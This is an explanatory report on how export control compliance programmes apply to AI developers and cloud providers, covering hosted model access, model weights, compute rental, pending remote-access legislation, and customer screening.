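# Applying export compliance programmes to AI developers and cloud providers

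## Export compliance programmes and the services AI companies sell

An export compliance programme is a company's standing set of procedures for obeying export controls, the laws that limit which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. European authorities call it an internal compliance programme. Such programmes are common among makers of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as lasers, machine tools and chemical pumps. Staff follow the programme when they classify a product, screen a customer, ask what the product is for, apply for a licence, file the paperwork and check their own work.

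AI developers and cloud providers now face some of the same questions. They sell access to models and computing power, mostly over a network and often to customers they never meet. In June 2026 a US order cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, and in November a US rule addressed remote access to advanced chips.

### Why the duty falls on companies

Much of the duty comes from UN Security Council *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to bind every member state. The Council mainly feared that terrorists and traffickers might acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must control the export, transit and re-export of related materials, including equipment and technology. They must also control the financing and transport of such trade, set up end-user controls and punish violations. The Council called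 on states to draw up control lists, but the WTO notes that neither the resolution nor the committee that oversees it prescribes a particular list.

The resolution binds governments, which pass the work on to exporters. BAFA's *Internal Compliance Programmes* (2018), a leaflet from the German export control office, gives the practical reason that an exporter knows the technical details of its goods and knows its customers abroad. No German statute explicitly requires a company to have a programme. BAFA derives the duty from managers' general obligation to supervise their business, and from a rule that lets officials make a licence depend on the applicant's reliability. A company that wants a licence for listed goods must name a chief export control officer from its top management, who is personally responsible for compliance. Intentionally exporting without a required licence can lead to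 up to five years in prison.

Other systems put less pressure on companies to adopt a compliance programme. In the United States, programmes are voluntary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) on dual-use items, acknowledges this in its *Export Compliance Guidelines*, which list "not required by the EAR" among the excuses that reluctant managers give and advise compliance staff to answer with the cost of violations. The European Commission's 2019 recommendation on compliance programmes is also non-binding, though licensing authorities consider a company's programme when they decide on applications, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *EU Publishes Non-Binding Guidance on Internal Compliance Programmes for Dual-Use Trade Controls* (2019).

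Convenience also encourages companies to adopt compliance programmes. Luxembourg requires a programme from any company that applies for a global licence, which covers a category of items and can cover several customers. According to OCEIT's *Internal Compliance Program (ICP)* (2020), the government's guide for exporters, a global licence lasts three years and an individual licence lasts one. Since 2021, EU law has normally required companies to have a programme to use a global licence.

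### What counts as knowing

Most exports need no licence. A control list identifies the exceptions by technical description, so an engineer with a data sheet can usually tell whether a product is on it. A catch-all control depends instead on what the exporter knows. Under BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, an exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, if it knows at the time of export that the item will be used to make chemical or biological weapons. BIS applies similar prohibitions to nuclear and missile uses. An unlisted valve that needed no licence may therefore need one after the exporter receives an email revealing that it will be put to such a use.

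Much therefore depends on the EAR definition of "knowledge", which BIS quoted in the Federal Register (2004). It covers both positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning the facts. The legal blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement says this standard has been in the EAR since 1996, and that US law against foreign bribery uses the same concept to cover bribes that companies pay through agents.

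*Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS's "know your customer" guidance, turns the definition into a procedure. Exporters start by looking for red flags, which are abnormal circumstances suggesting that an export may be headed for an improper use, user or destination. Examples include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, or a buyer declining installation that the price already includes. Without a red flag, the exporter may take the customer at its word and has no general duty to verify. If a red flag appears, the exporter has to inquire and then reassess all the information. If it is still suspicious, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait.

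Deliberately avoiding information about a sale, which BIS calls self-blinding, does not protect an exporter and usually makes its position worse in an enforcement case. BIS gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to keep customers from discussing the end use. What a single employee knows may also count as the company's knowledge, so BIS wants sales staff to have a clear way to pass information to a senior official who can evaluate it.

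In May 2025, BIS (2025) applied the catch-all controls to AI training. A supplier may need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data-centre operator if it knows that the operator will train models for companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and that the models will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS also counts a change of end use or end user within one country as a transfer, so a chip can come under a licence requirement without being moved.

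Two more definitions matter for AI services. BIS defines the end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, which excludes forwarding agents and other intermediaries. A deemed export is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. US permanent residents and people with protected status are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. Manufacturers mostly encounter the rule when they hire foreign engineers.

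### The elements of a programme

BIS names eight elements, which it summarises on its page *Export Compliance Programs (ECPs)*:

1. Management commitment: senior managers back the programme in public, fund it and support training.
2. Risk assessment: the company looks for its own weak points at least once a year.
3. Export authorisation: written procedures cover jurisdiction, classification, licensing and screening.
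4. Recordkeeping: named staff keep the records that the EAR require.
5. Training: all employees learn the rules, including support staff whose work touches exports.
6. Audits: regular reviews test whether staff follow the procedures and whether the procedures are enough.
7. Violations and corrective action: the company has a set way to handle a breach and prevent the next one.
8. Building and maintaining the programme: the manual keeps up with the company's actual exports.

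The European Commission's recommendation has seven, which the law firm Dentons tabulates in Mondaq's *Sanctions Update EU Commission Adopts Guidance On Dual-Use Internal Compliance Programs*:

1. Top-level management commitment: a written statement of support, with resources behind it.
2. Organisation, responsibilities and resources: a written structure shows who answers for compliance.
3. Training and awareness: control staff take compulsory periodic courses, and everyone else learns the basics.
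4. Transaction screening: staff classify the item, assess the risk of the deal, settle the licence question and check that the shipment meets the licence's conditions.
5. Performance review, audits, reporting and corrective action: random checks run alongside daily work, and audits cover the whole programme.
6. Recordkeeping and documentation: staff can find any document for as long as national law requires them to keep it.
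7. Physical and information security: safeguards stop people from reaching or removing controlled items without permission.

The lists largely overlap but differ somewhat in emphasis. Only the EU list makes security a separate element, while BIS does the same for risk assessment, which the Commission covers under its other elements. BIS calls management commitment the most important factor in a programme's success. The Commission, whose text OCEIT reproduces, considers transaction screening the most critical element in day-to-day operation. The Commission also wants control staff to have the power to stop a transaction and to be as free as possible of conflicts of interest. It gives the example of a company where the legal department, not sales, makes the final decision to ship.

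### One sale, from enquiry to archive

Suppose a trading company abroad asks a US manufacturer for six seal-less pumps lined with a corrosion-resistant plastic. A dye factory needs such pumps to move acids, but so does a chemical weapons plant.

The order desk screens the names in the enquiry against the US government's lists of restricted parties. It also checks whether the buyer is a reseller and whether its street address, website and email domain look like those of a real business. The company then determines which agency has jurisdiction, which is BIS because the pump is a dual-use item and not a weapon. Engineers classify the pump by comparing its materials and flow rate with the Commerce Control List, where entry 2B350 covers pumps of this kind. If they cannot decide, BIS will classify it on request. The entry gives the reasons for control, and a country chart shows whether those reasons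 require a licence for this destination. The company then checks whether an exception applies.

Meanwhile, someone has to identify each party's role in the order. The trading company is the purchaser. A freight agent may be an intermediate consignee, which handles the goods on the way, and the ultimate consignee is the party abroad that receives them. Nobody has named an end user yet, which is a red flag, so a clerk puts the order on hold. BIS advises that any employee should be able to place a hold, but that only designated people should be able to lift it. The trading company names a dye factory and sends a signed end-use statement. The compliance officer checks that the factory exists, that dye-making requires such pumps and that six is a plausible number, and then lifts the hold.

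The manufacturer applies for the licence, naming all these parties and supplying documents about the deal. When the licence arrives, often with conditions, the shipping department makes a final check that the papers are complete, the route makes sense, nobody has asked for odd labelling, and a second screening finds no new match. The manufacturer then ships the pumps and keeps the file for at least five years from the latest export or re-export. BIS suggests including papers that the rules don't require, such as a note of who classified the pump and why. After shipment, the manufacturer hears about the pumps mainly through service calls and orders for spare parts, and it cannot switch them off.

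### What AI companies sell

This sequence was already difficult to apply to software before AI. In its recommendation, the Commission asks exporters to take particular care in classifying software and technology that they can send by email or offer through a cloud service abroad. AI companies sell four main kinds of service, and what the provider knows about its customer differs with each.

Hosted model access means using a model that stays on the provider's servers. A person types a request into an app, or a customer's software sends one through a programming interface (API), and the servers run the model and return only the answer. Because the provider's machines process every exchange, it can in principle read all of it, along with the account details, payment method and network address. How much it keeps depends on its policies and contracts, and some business customers negotiate for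 no retention. The provider cannot see what the customer does with an answer afterwards. If the customer has built its own product on the API, the provider often cannot see who is behind a request either. The provider can immediately refuse a request or close an account, but it cannot recall answers it has already given. A customer may have saved thousands of them to train its own model, a practice called distillation.

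With fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples and the provider trains an existing model further on them. The altered model usually remains on the provider's servers, and the customer uses it through the API. The provider therefore sees everything it would see with hosted access. It also sees the training examples, which may reveal more about the customer's purpose than any one request, and it can delete the altered model. Some services, mainly those that work with openly published models, let the customer download the altered model, and the provider then can't see or control how the customer uses the downloaded copy.

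Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own hardware, alter it and copy it again without the developer knowing. A developer may deliver weights privately under a contract, which can include limits on use, inspection rights or a duty to delete, and it then knows the first recipient. Or it may post the weights for anyone to download, possibly without giving a name. Either way, the developer has no technical means of withdrawing a copy that runs on someone else's machines.

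Compute rental, which the rules call infrastructure as a service (IaaS), is remote use of the provider's chips for a fee. The customer gets a login, installs its own software and brings its own data. The provider knows who pays, which chips the customer has, for how long, and roughly how much data goes in and out. It ordinarily does not look at the work itself, and encryption may prevent it from doing so. It can cut off access to the chips at any moment, but not to a model the customer has already trained and copied elsewhere. As of January 2026, BIS's list of red flags included this risk for providers that help certain foreign-owned customers train advanced models. BIS reasoned that model weights, being digital, might easily be sent to a country for which an export licence is required, and it wanted the provider to ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

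AI companies often sell their services through other companies. A developer may license its model to a large cloud platform, which runs the model in its own data centres and sells access under its own contracts. The platform then holds the customer's identity and the logs, and its agreement with the developer determines what the developer learns. A reseller may buy API access in bulk and sell it on, so that a single account with the developer covers thousands of users it doesn't know. Compute can also pass through several companies, as when a chip maker supplies a data centre, which serves a rental company, which serves the tenant who trains the model.

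In its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS suggests that chip sellers have buyers promise in writing to obey the EAR and to pass the same requirements on to their own customers. A buyer that rents out computing power would also attest that it gives no access to advanced chips for training models on behalf of parties headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. If it cannot affirm that its users are headquartered outside China, BIS treats that as a red flag for the seller.

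## Deciding which models and services are controlled

The manufacturer was clearly exporting when it shipped its six pumps, and the harder question was whether the pumps were on the Commerce Control List. If a customer in Jakarta sends text to an AI company's server in Virginia and gets text back, the company must first decide whether anything has left the United States in the legal sense, and only then whether it is on a control list.

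### Rented computers and hosted software

US practice on this point rests largely on advisory opinions, which are letters in which BIS tells a company how the EAR apply to an activity it is planning. A company asked about cloud computing in October 2008, and BIS replied in January 2009 that the EAR do not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. If the provider also sends software or manuals that are not publicly available, it may be exporting them.

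BIS then considered who exports the results that a customer downloads. Under the EAR, an exporter has to be in the United States and has to be a "principal party in interest", meaning one of the parties that mainly benefit from the transaction, with the power to decide whether an item leaves the country. BIS reasoned that the customer benefits from exporting its own data, so the provider is not the exporter unless it acts as the customer's agent. A foreign customer cannot be the exporter either, since it is not in the United States. BIS did not explain in the opinion who would then apply for a licence, but it did tell providers that they need not ask about a customer's nationality.

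Two more opinions extended this reasoning. In 2011 BIS found that a cloud provider needs no deemed export licences for foreign IT staff who can access customers' controlled data, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) concluded that BIS had put the burden of compliance on the cloud's users. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covered software that customers use on the provider's server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, because the foreign user sends in data and gets processed data back. Foreign governments could use certain encryption software this way without the licence that a download would require.

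Renting out compute is not in itself an export, and giving customers access to a hosted model does not export the model. Fine-tuning a hosted model is not an export either, as long as the altered model stays on the provider's servers. If a customer abroad downloads the altered model, the provider has exported it. A developer that delivers weights to a foreign buyer has also made an export.

Companies can rely on the opinions less than it may appear, because BIS tied each one to the facts in the request. The company that wrote in 2008 said the provider could not see which application a customer was running, whereas a hosted model provider can usually read every request. The company also said that customers used a shifting pool of machines, so nobody could tell which customer was using which machine. On that basis BIS set aside a ban on access by nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan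 and Syria, which otherwise applied to computers exported under a particular licence exception. A tenant who reserves a named cluster of AI chips for three months is in a different position, because the provider knows which machines that tenant is using. BIS warned that any departure from the stated facts might change a company's obligations.

Latham & Watkins describe a 2016 end-to-end encryption rule under which sending unclassified technology or source code abroad is not an export if strong encryption protects it throughout and the sender does not intentionally store it in an arms-embargoed country. The export happens when someone gives a person abroad the password or key. If weights count as technology, a US developer could keep an encrypted backup of them in Frankfurt without exporting them. A Frankfurt server that answers customers' requests fits the rule less easily, because it has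 to decrypt the weights to run the model.

In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for data centres that will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned customers, among others. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule materially narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn it.

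### Openly released weights

The EAR do not apply to published technology and software. Under section 734.7, unclassified information counts as published once it is publicly available without restrictions on further dissemination, and posting it on an open website is enough. Model weights that anyone can download therefore generally fall outside the regulations, including the catch-all controls on items subject to the EAR.

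The exclusion for published material has an odd result from a security point of view. A developer that sends weights privately to one foreign laboratory has exported an item and must check the destination, the user and the end use, but it has none of those duties if it posts the same file publicly. The exclusion protects open science and publishing, and its drafters had no reason to consider a file that a recipient can run as a working system.

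Many open releases come with conditions that make it less clear whether the exclusion applies. Some developers ask people to give a name and wait for approval before downloading, and some licences limit redistribution. A developer that relies on the exclusion should check that its terms leave the public free to pass the weights on. BIS can also narrow the exclusion by regulation. Since 2020, section 734.7 has kept certain firearm files under control even when someone posts them online, if a 3D printer or machine tool can use them directly to make a frame or receiver. BIS could in principle write a similar exception for some model weights.

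### Services that need a licence without an export

A company can need a licence even when it exports nothing. Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what US persons do, and the term covers US companies as well as citizens and permanent residents wherever they work. In 2009 BIS told cloud providers that renting out computers was not an export, but that they needed a licence if they knew the service would directly assist a chemical or biological weapons programme anywhere, or a missile programme in certain countries. BIS has since widened the section to cover services that a US person knows "may assist or benefit" such a programme, as well as support for some foreign military intelligence bodies.

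This control carries over to AI services better than most because it applies whether or not anyone moved or published the model's weights. It does depend on knowledge, which a provider that rents out a cluster and never sees the work will seldom have. A hosted model provider probably has it if its staff have read a conversation about culturing a pathogen for an attack.

Separately, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions that restrict services as well as goods. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* criticised BIS's 2014 opinion for leaving this out. It gave the example of a US provider that breaches OFAC's rules by providing a service to a user in Iran, even though it exports no software to that user. An AI company that relied only on the BIS opinions would miss this restriction on services.

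### When an answer contains controlled information

Suppose an engineer abroad asks a hosted model how to bond a corrosion-resistant lining to the casing of a pump covered by entry 2B350, and the model gives a usable method. The Commerce Control List covers both such pumps and the technology for making them. The EAR define technology as information necessary for activities including the development, production or use of an item. If an employee of a pump manufacturer emailed the engineer the same unpublished method, the manufacturer would be exporting technology.

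The model's weights and software have stayed in the United States, so only the information in its answer could have been exported. BIS allowed for this in 2014, when it wrote that ["there may be export of technology"](BIS) even though no software was exported.

Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) warns that remote access to controlled technology can be an export to the user's country. It is unclear who the exporter would be if a model generated the controlled information.

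The provider's best defence, based on the 2009 opinion, is that the answer to a user's question resembles the data that a cloud customer produces on rented machines. The user asked the question and benefits from the answer. The provider did not choose the topic and may not know what the answer contains.

The comparison is weaker, however, when a model's user supplies only a question. The technical content of the answer then comes from weights that the developer trained, and the provider's server sends it. The cloud customer of 2009 supplied its own data, so the technical content of the results came largely from the customer. A model provider also has more control over what leaves the country than a cloud host did, since it decides which requests the model refuses.

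Deciding what is controlled is much easier if the information is already public. A model that paraphrases an open textbook exports nothing controlled. But even if most of the training text was public, a provider can't assume that every answer is. The developer may have trained the model on confidential documents, or the model may work out a temperature or a mixture that nobody has published. Each step of a process can also be public while the working sequence is not. The test in section 734.7 is whether somebody has made the information available, and nobody has made that sequence available, though one can argue that a sequence anyone could assemble from public sources is public too.

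This matters because a licence requirement for listed technology applies whatever the exporter knows, so an exporter can face civil penalties for an unlicensed export it made unknowingly. If the provider of a hosted model is the exporter of its answers, it is liable for text that no employee has read, in quantities that no classification team could review. The same problem arises when a foreign national reads an answer inside the United States. The deemed export rule would then make that person's citizenship matter, although BIS told cloud providers that they need not ask about it.

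The case for treating the provider as the exporter is strongest when a developer trains a model on unpublished chip designs and sells access abroad, because the model then works much like an archive of drawings. It is weakest when a customer uploads its own drawing and asks the model to translate the labels. Most technical answers fall between these two cases, and the three BIS opinions, which all predate commercial language models, do not settle who the exporter is. But if a US customer sends an answer to a foreign supplier, the customer is the exporter under the reasoning of the 2009 opinion.

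### The listing of closed model weights

Once a company has identified an export, it looks for the item on the control list, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added ECCN 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced AI models. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so BIS grouped weights with technical information rather than software.

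Entry 4E091 covered models with unpublished weights if their training had used more than 10²⁶ computational operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). BIS also added a foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to some items made abroad with US technology, so the control could apply to weights produced outside the country. For compute rental, BIS created a presumption that some services to Chinese customers would lead to an unauthorised export of a 4E091 model, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*. A provider might therefore have had to consider a model that did not yet exist when the customer signed up.

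None of this took practical effect. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and its head told staff not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The entry stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally removed it along with most of the rest of the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

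Closed weights now have no entry of their own on the Commerce Control List. Unless another entry covers them, they fall into EAR99, the category for items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list. A developer can send EAR99 items to most destinations without a licence, but it still has to check for embargoes, restricted parties and the end uses that trigger catch-all controls.

The threshold had one real attraction, which was that an engineer could calculate it. A common approximation, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues used in a 2020 paper on how language models improve with scale, multiplies three numbers:

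training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and tokens are the word fragments in the training data. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count. With 1 trillion parameters in use and 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold. With 200 billion parameters and the same data, it is 2.4 × 10²⁵, about a quarter of the threshold.

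Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, has since supplied evidence that the threshold was too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Even if BIS had enforced 4E091, a developer could have sent those models' weights abroad without the licence that the entry was meant to require. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, so any fixed threshold will let through stronger models each year. He also says that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high. Officials who relied on those estimates would have wrongly placed some models above the threshold, so they would have needed the developer's own records.

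A lower threshold would catch more dangerous models but also more harmless ones, because the number of operations used to train a model does not indicate whether it learned virology or video editing.

### Classifying by capability

AI developers already sort their models by dangerous capability under their own safety frameworks, which are company policies, not export rules. These frameworks also set the safeguards that each capability requires. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to people with basic relevant training who want to create a known biological or chemical threat. The rating rises to "Critical" if the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the engineering or synthesis itself when connected to laboratory equipment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling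 Policy*, revised in February 2026, similarly distinguishes between significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds make known kinds of weapon and helping better-resourced expert teams make new ones.

Capability thresholds are much closer than a count of operations to what an export control official cares about, but they are also much harder to apply. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The trial tested only written plans, so it could not show whether anyone would have succeeded in a laboratory. Anthropic decided that it could not rule out the dangerous capability and applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. That is sensible for a safety policy, but an exporter facing penalties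 would want a firmer answer, and a competitor could reach a different conclusion from similar results.

Unlike a pump's flow rate, a model's rating can change after release. Users find better prompts, connect the model to search engines or laboratory software, or run many copies together. Someone may fine-tune it on specialist data, and researchers may devise a harder test or find a way around the safeguards. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed for this by requiring a new assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had built up, even if the underlying model was the same. If the model is hosted, the provider can add filters or narrow access the same day its rating rises. An export classification normally determines what a company may send before anything is sent, so a later rating comes too late for weights that have already gone abroad.

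A workable rule might use training compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which need a licence. Capable models trained with little compute would still go untested unless regulators regularly lowered the compute threshold.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Neither kind of threshold can control the use of a hosted model if that use does not count as an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would close that gap by extending BIS's authority over exports, re-exports and transfers to remote access. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. According to Latham & Watkins, the House passed the current version on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Freshfields reported on 30 July 2026 that the Senate companion bill was still awaiting a vote, and thought the measure could become law on its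 own or as part of the annual defence bill.

The House bill is much broader than the Senate's. The House's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), printed in the Congressional Record, covers access by any foreign person to any item under US export jurisdiction if the Secretary of Commerce determines that its use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) covers only items on the Commerce Control List and users linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and the use must have "demonstrated" a serious risk. One of the Senate bill's examples of such a use is training a model that substantially lowers the barrier to making weapons of mass destruction, which is close to the developers' own capability thresholds. The Senate version would expire after ten years.

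During the House debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner, who supported the bill, said it was limited to users from those four countries. The House text contains no such limit.

The versions also differ in which AI services they cover. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, sorts cloud services into the categories used by NIST, the US standards institute, and proposes an amendment to the Senate bill. The table applies those categories to three services that AI companies sell.

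| Service | NIST category | House bill | Senate bill | IAPS amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute rental | Infrastructure as a service | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Fine-tuning on the provider's platform | Platform as a service | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Hosted model access | Software as a service | Apparently covered | Not covered | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the amendment would include managed services that let a customer "operate" a model. Under any of these texts, BIS would still have to write regulations before a provider needed a licence.

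Supporters argue that the law should treat renting a chip like buying one. Representative Bill Huizenga put it this way in the House: ["you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either"]

IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and calculates that this would raise China's total access to advanced AI computing power by about 60%. *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by the advocacy group FDD Action, calls the current situation a dangerous loophole.

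Section 744.6 already covers a US provider that knowingly supports a weapons programme, and the November 2026 rule uses BIS's existing power over chips to restrict some rentals. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the bill, therefore goes too far in saying that BIS has no authority to require a licence when bad actors train models on chips under US jurisdiction. The bill would add direct authority over access itself, including access to software and to chips already in place.

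Critics worry mainly about the bill's breadth. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) warns that it could significantly disrupt cloud companies, which have based their compliance work on the BIS position for nearly twenty years. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, which discusses an earlier version alongside a bill on exports of AI systems, says the two would probably hold back foreign adversaries but expects them also to limit US innovation. IAPS supports the legislation but cautions that a very broad text could give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary software.

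The House bill defines remote access as access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", but leaves the standard for criminal liability unchanged. A negligence standard could expose a provider to liability if it saw no red flag but should still have checked, although the wording does not make clear whether the negligence must be the provider's or the user's.

Legislation is needed for hosted models partly to make the rules clearer. The June 2026 order to Anthropic required a licence for sending its models out of the country "in any manner". IAPS finds it unclear whether that included remote use without a transfer of weights. Anthropic evidently read the order broadly, because it cut off access through its applications. A statute could settle whether remote use is covered and also set limits, which an order to a single company does not.

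### European and Chinese rules

EU law defines exports more broadly. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, a company exports software or technology when it transmits them electronically to a destination outside the Union or makes them available in electronic form to people there. A German firm that puts a controlled drawing on a server for a customer in Brazil has exported it, even before the customer opens the file. The regulation does not specify whether letting a customer use software without downloading it counts as making it "available", so a European provider of hosted models has no direct equivalent of the 2014 BIS opinion to rely on.

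The regulation defines the exporter of intangible items as whoever decides to transmit them or make them available. This definition fits a model provider somewhat better than the American test of who benefits most, since the provider decides to offer the service. The provider could still argue that it never decided to transmit a particular answer.

Europe also controls technical assistance, which includes instruction, advice and the electronic transfer of working knowledge. A model's answer to an engineer could plausibly count. But the control applies only to assistance related to listed dual-use items, and only where those items may be used in a weapons programme or for certain military purposes. A provider needs authorisation if the authorities have told it of such a use. If the provider is already aware of one, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether it needs authorisation.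 Information in the public domain is exempt. The American control on US persons is broader in that it covers services that involve no listed item.

China's proposed rules separate hosted access from transfer more explicitly. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese developer could therefore serve foreign customers from Shanghai without a licence, but might need one to put a copy of the same model in a Singapore data centre. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's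 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. This suggests a developer would still need approval to release a restricted model's weights for the first time, whereas in the United States publishing them generally takes them outside the EAR.

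## Identifying customers and their owners

Once a company has decided whether its export is controlled, it has to find out who will receive it. The pump manufacturer had only a few parties to check, each with a street address. An AI company may gain thousands of customers in a day and know little about most of them beyond an email address and a card number.

### Screening a buyer of goods

To start screening a buyer, a clerk searches the government's lists of restricted parties for the buyer's full legal name, any trading names and, if possible, the name in its original script. The US government combines its main lists in a free search tool, the Consolidated Screening List. The search has to allow for inexact matches, because an Arabic or Chinese name can have several spellings in Latin letters. A looser search finds more listed parties but also flags more innocent people with similar names.

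The clerk then checks the buyer's address. BIS's Entity List names foreign parties that need a licence to receive some or all items subject to the EAR. Restricted companies sometimes buy through newly formed ones, so in 2024 BIS added eight Hong Kong addresses to the list. A buyer at one of those addresses can need a licence even if its own name appears on no list. Next, the clerk looks for the buyer's owners in company registries, annual reports and commercial databases, or asks the buyer for a chart of its shareholders.

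If a name matches, someone has to check whether it belongs to the same person or company. Suppose a director of the dye factory shares a name with a listed arms broker. The clerk compares dates of birth, addresses and lines of business. If they clearly differ, the clerk records why and releases the order. If they agree, or the details are missing, the order stays on hold and goes to the compliance officer.

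A true match does not always rule out a sale, because the lists have different effects. A party on the Entity List may still receive goods under a licence, but US companies generally may not deal at all with people and companies whose assets the Treasury has blocked. BIS has not treated the use of hosted software as an export, so an Entity List match does not by itself oblige an AI provider to refuse hosted model access. The provider would usually need a licence, however, before sending that customer model weights. Treasury sanctions cover services as well, so the provider has to refuse a blocked customer.

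### Accounts opened in minutes

Most AI accounts begin with far less information. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* says that new users no longer need a telephone number to open an account, but they need one to create their first API key, the code that lets a customer's software call the model. Cloud companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2021 that they collected no uniform set of data but normally required an email address and a payment method, according to the bureau's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule on identifying cloud customers.

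Each piece of information that a provider can collect proves something fairly narrow:

| Signal | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Someone controls the mailbox; a company domain suggests an employer | The person's real name |
| Payment card | A bank or card company issued the card, and in which country | Whether the cardholder is the user |
| Network address | The network the connection comes from, and usually its country | The user's real location, if the traffic passes through an intermediary |
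| Telephone number | Someone could receive a code on that number | Who that was, and whether they still have the number |
| Identity document with a selfie | A person's name and date of birth; a passport also shows a nationality | Who uses the account afterwards, and on whose behalf |
| Company registration | A legal entity exists, and where | Who owns it, and whether the applicant works for it |

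The signals are more useful together. A payment card from one country, an internet connection from a second and a company registration from a third might indicate a front company, but the customer could also be a consultant on a business trip. A mismatch is a reason to ask the customer for an explanation, as an odd delivery address would be on an order for pumps.

List screening is harder when a provider holds only a customer's name and email address, because it has no date of birth or street address with which to rule out a false match. Software can compare a million names with the lists overnight, but to resolve a possible match the provider has to ask the customer for more information, and someone has to read the answer. BIS estimated that an employee would take 20 minutes on average to identify and verify one cloud customer and record the result. At that rate, a million new customers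 would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 170 people.

A provider therefore needs to check customers in stages. It can check everyone's location at the start and screen customers' names once they begin paying. It can wait to check company records and ownership until a customer wants to spend heavily or download a fine-tuned model, which counts as an export. Some developers also vet users before giving them access to restricted capabilities.

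A manufacturer screens each order, but an AI provider serves the same customer every day, so it has to screen existing accounts again whenever a screening list changes and ask business customers to report changes of ownership.

### Identity, location, nationality and ownership

A provider can know who a customer is and still not know which rules apply. Sanctions lists name particular people and companies, so a provider needs the customer's identity to check them. Embargoes and developers' regional restrictions mostly depend on where the customer is. The deemed export rule depends on nationality, and several newer rules depend on who owns a business.

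A customer's nationality may not match their location, as an account dispute in October 2026 shows. A Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa was paying for Claude, which Anthropic offers there. Anthropic asked for identification, and the user said the company suspended the account immediately after receiving a Russian passport. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported similar experiences among users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia, but found no independent evidence that nationality alone was the cause. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists creating an account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban after verification, but does not mention nationality. If the passports led to the suspensions, Anthropic may have been using nationality as a rough guide to location, which would wrongly exclude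 emigrants.

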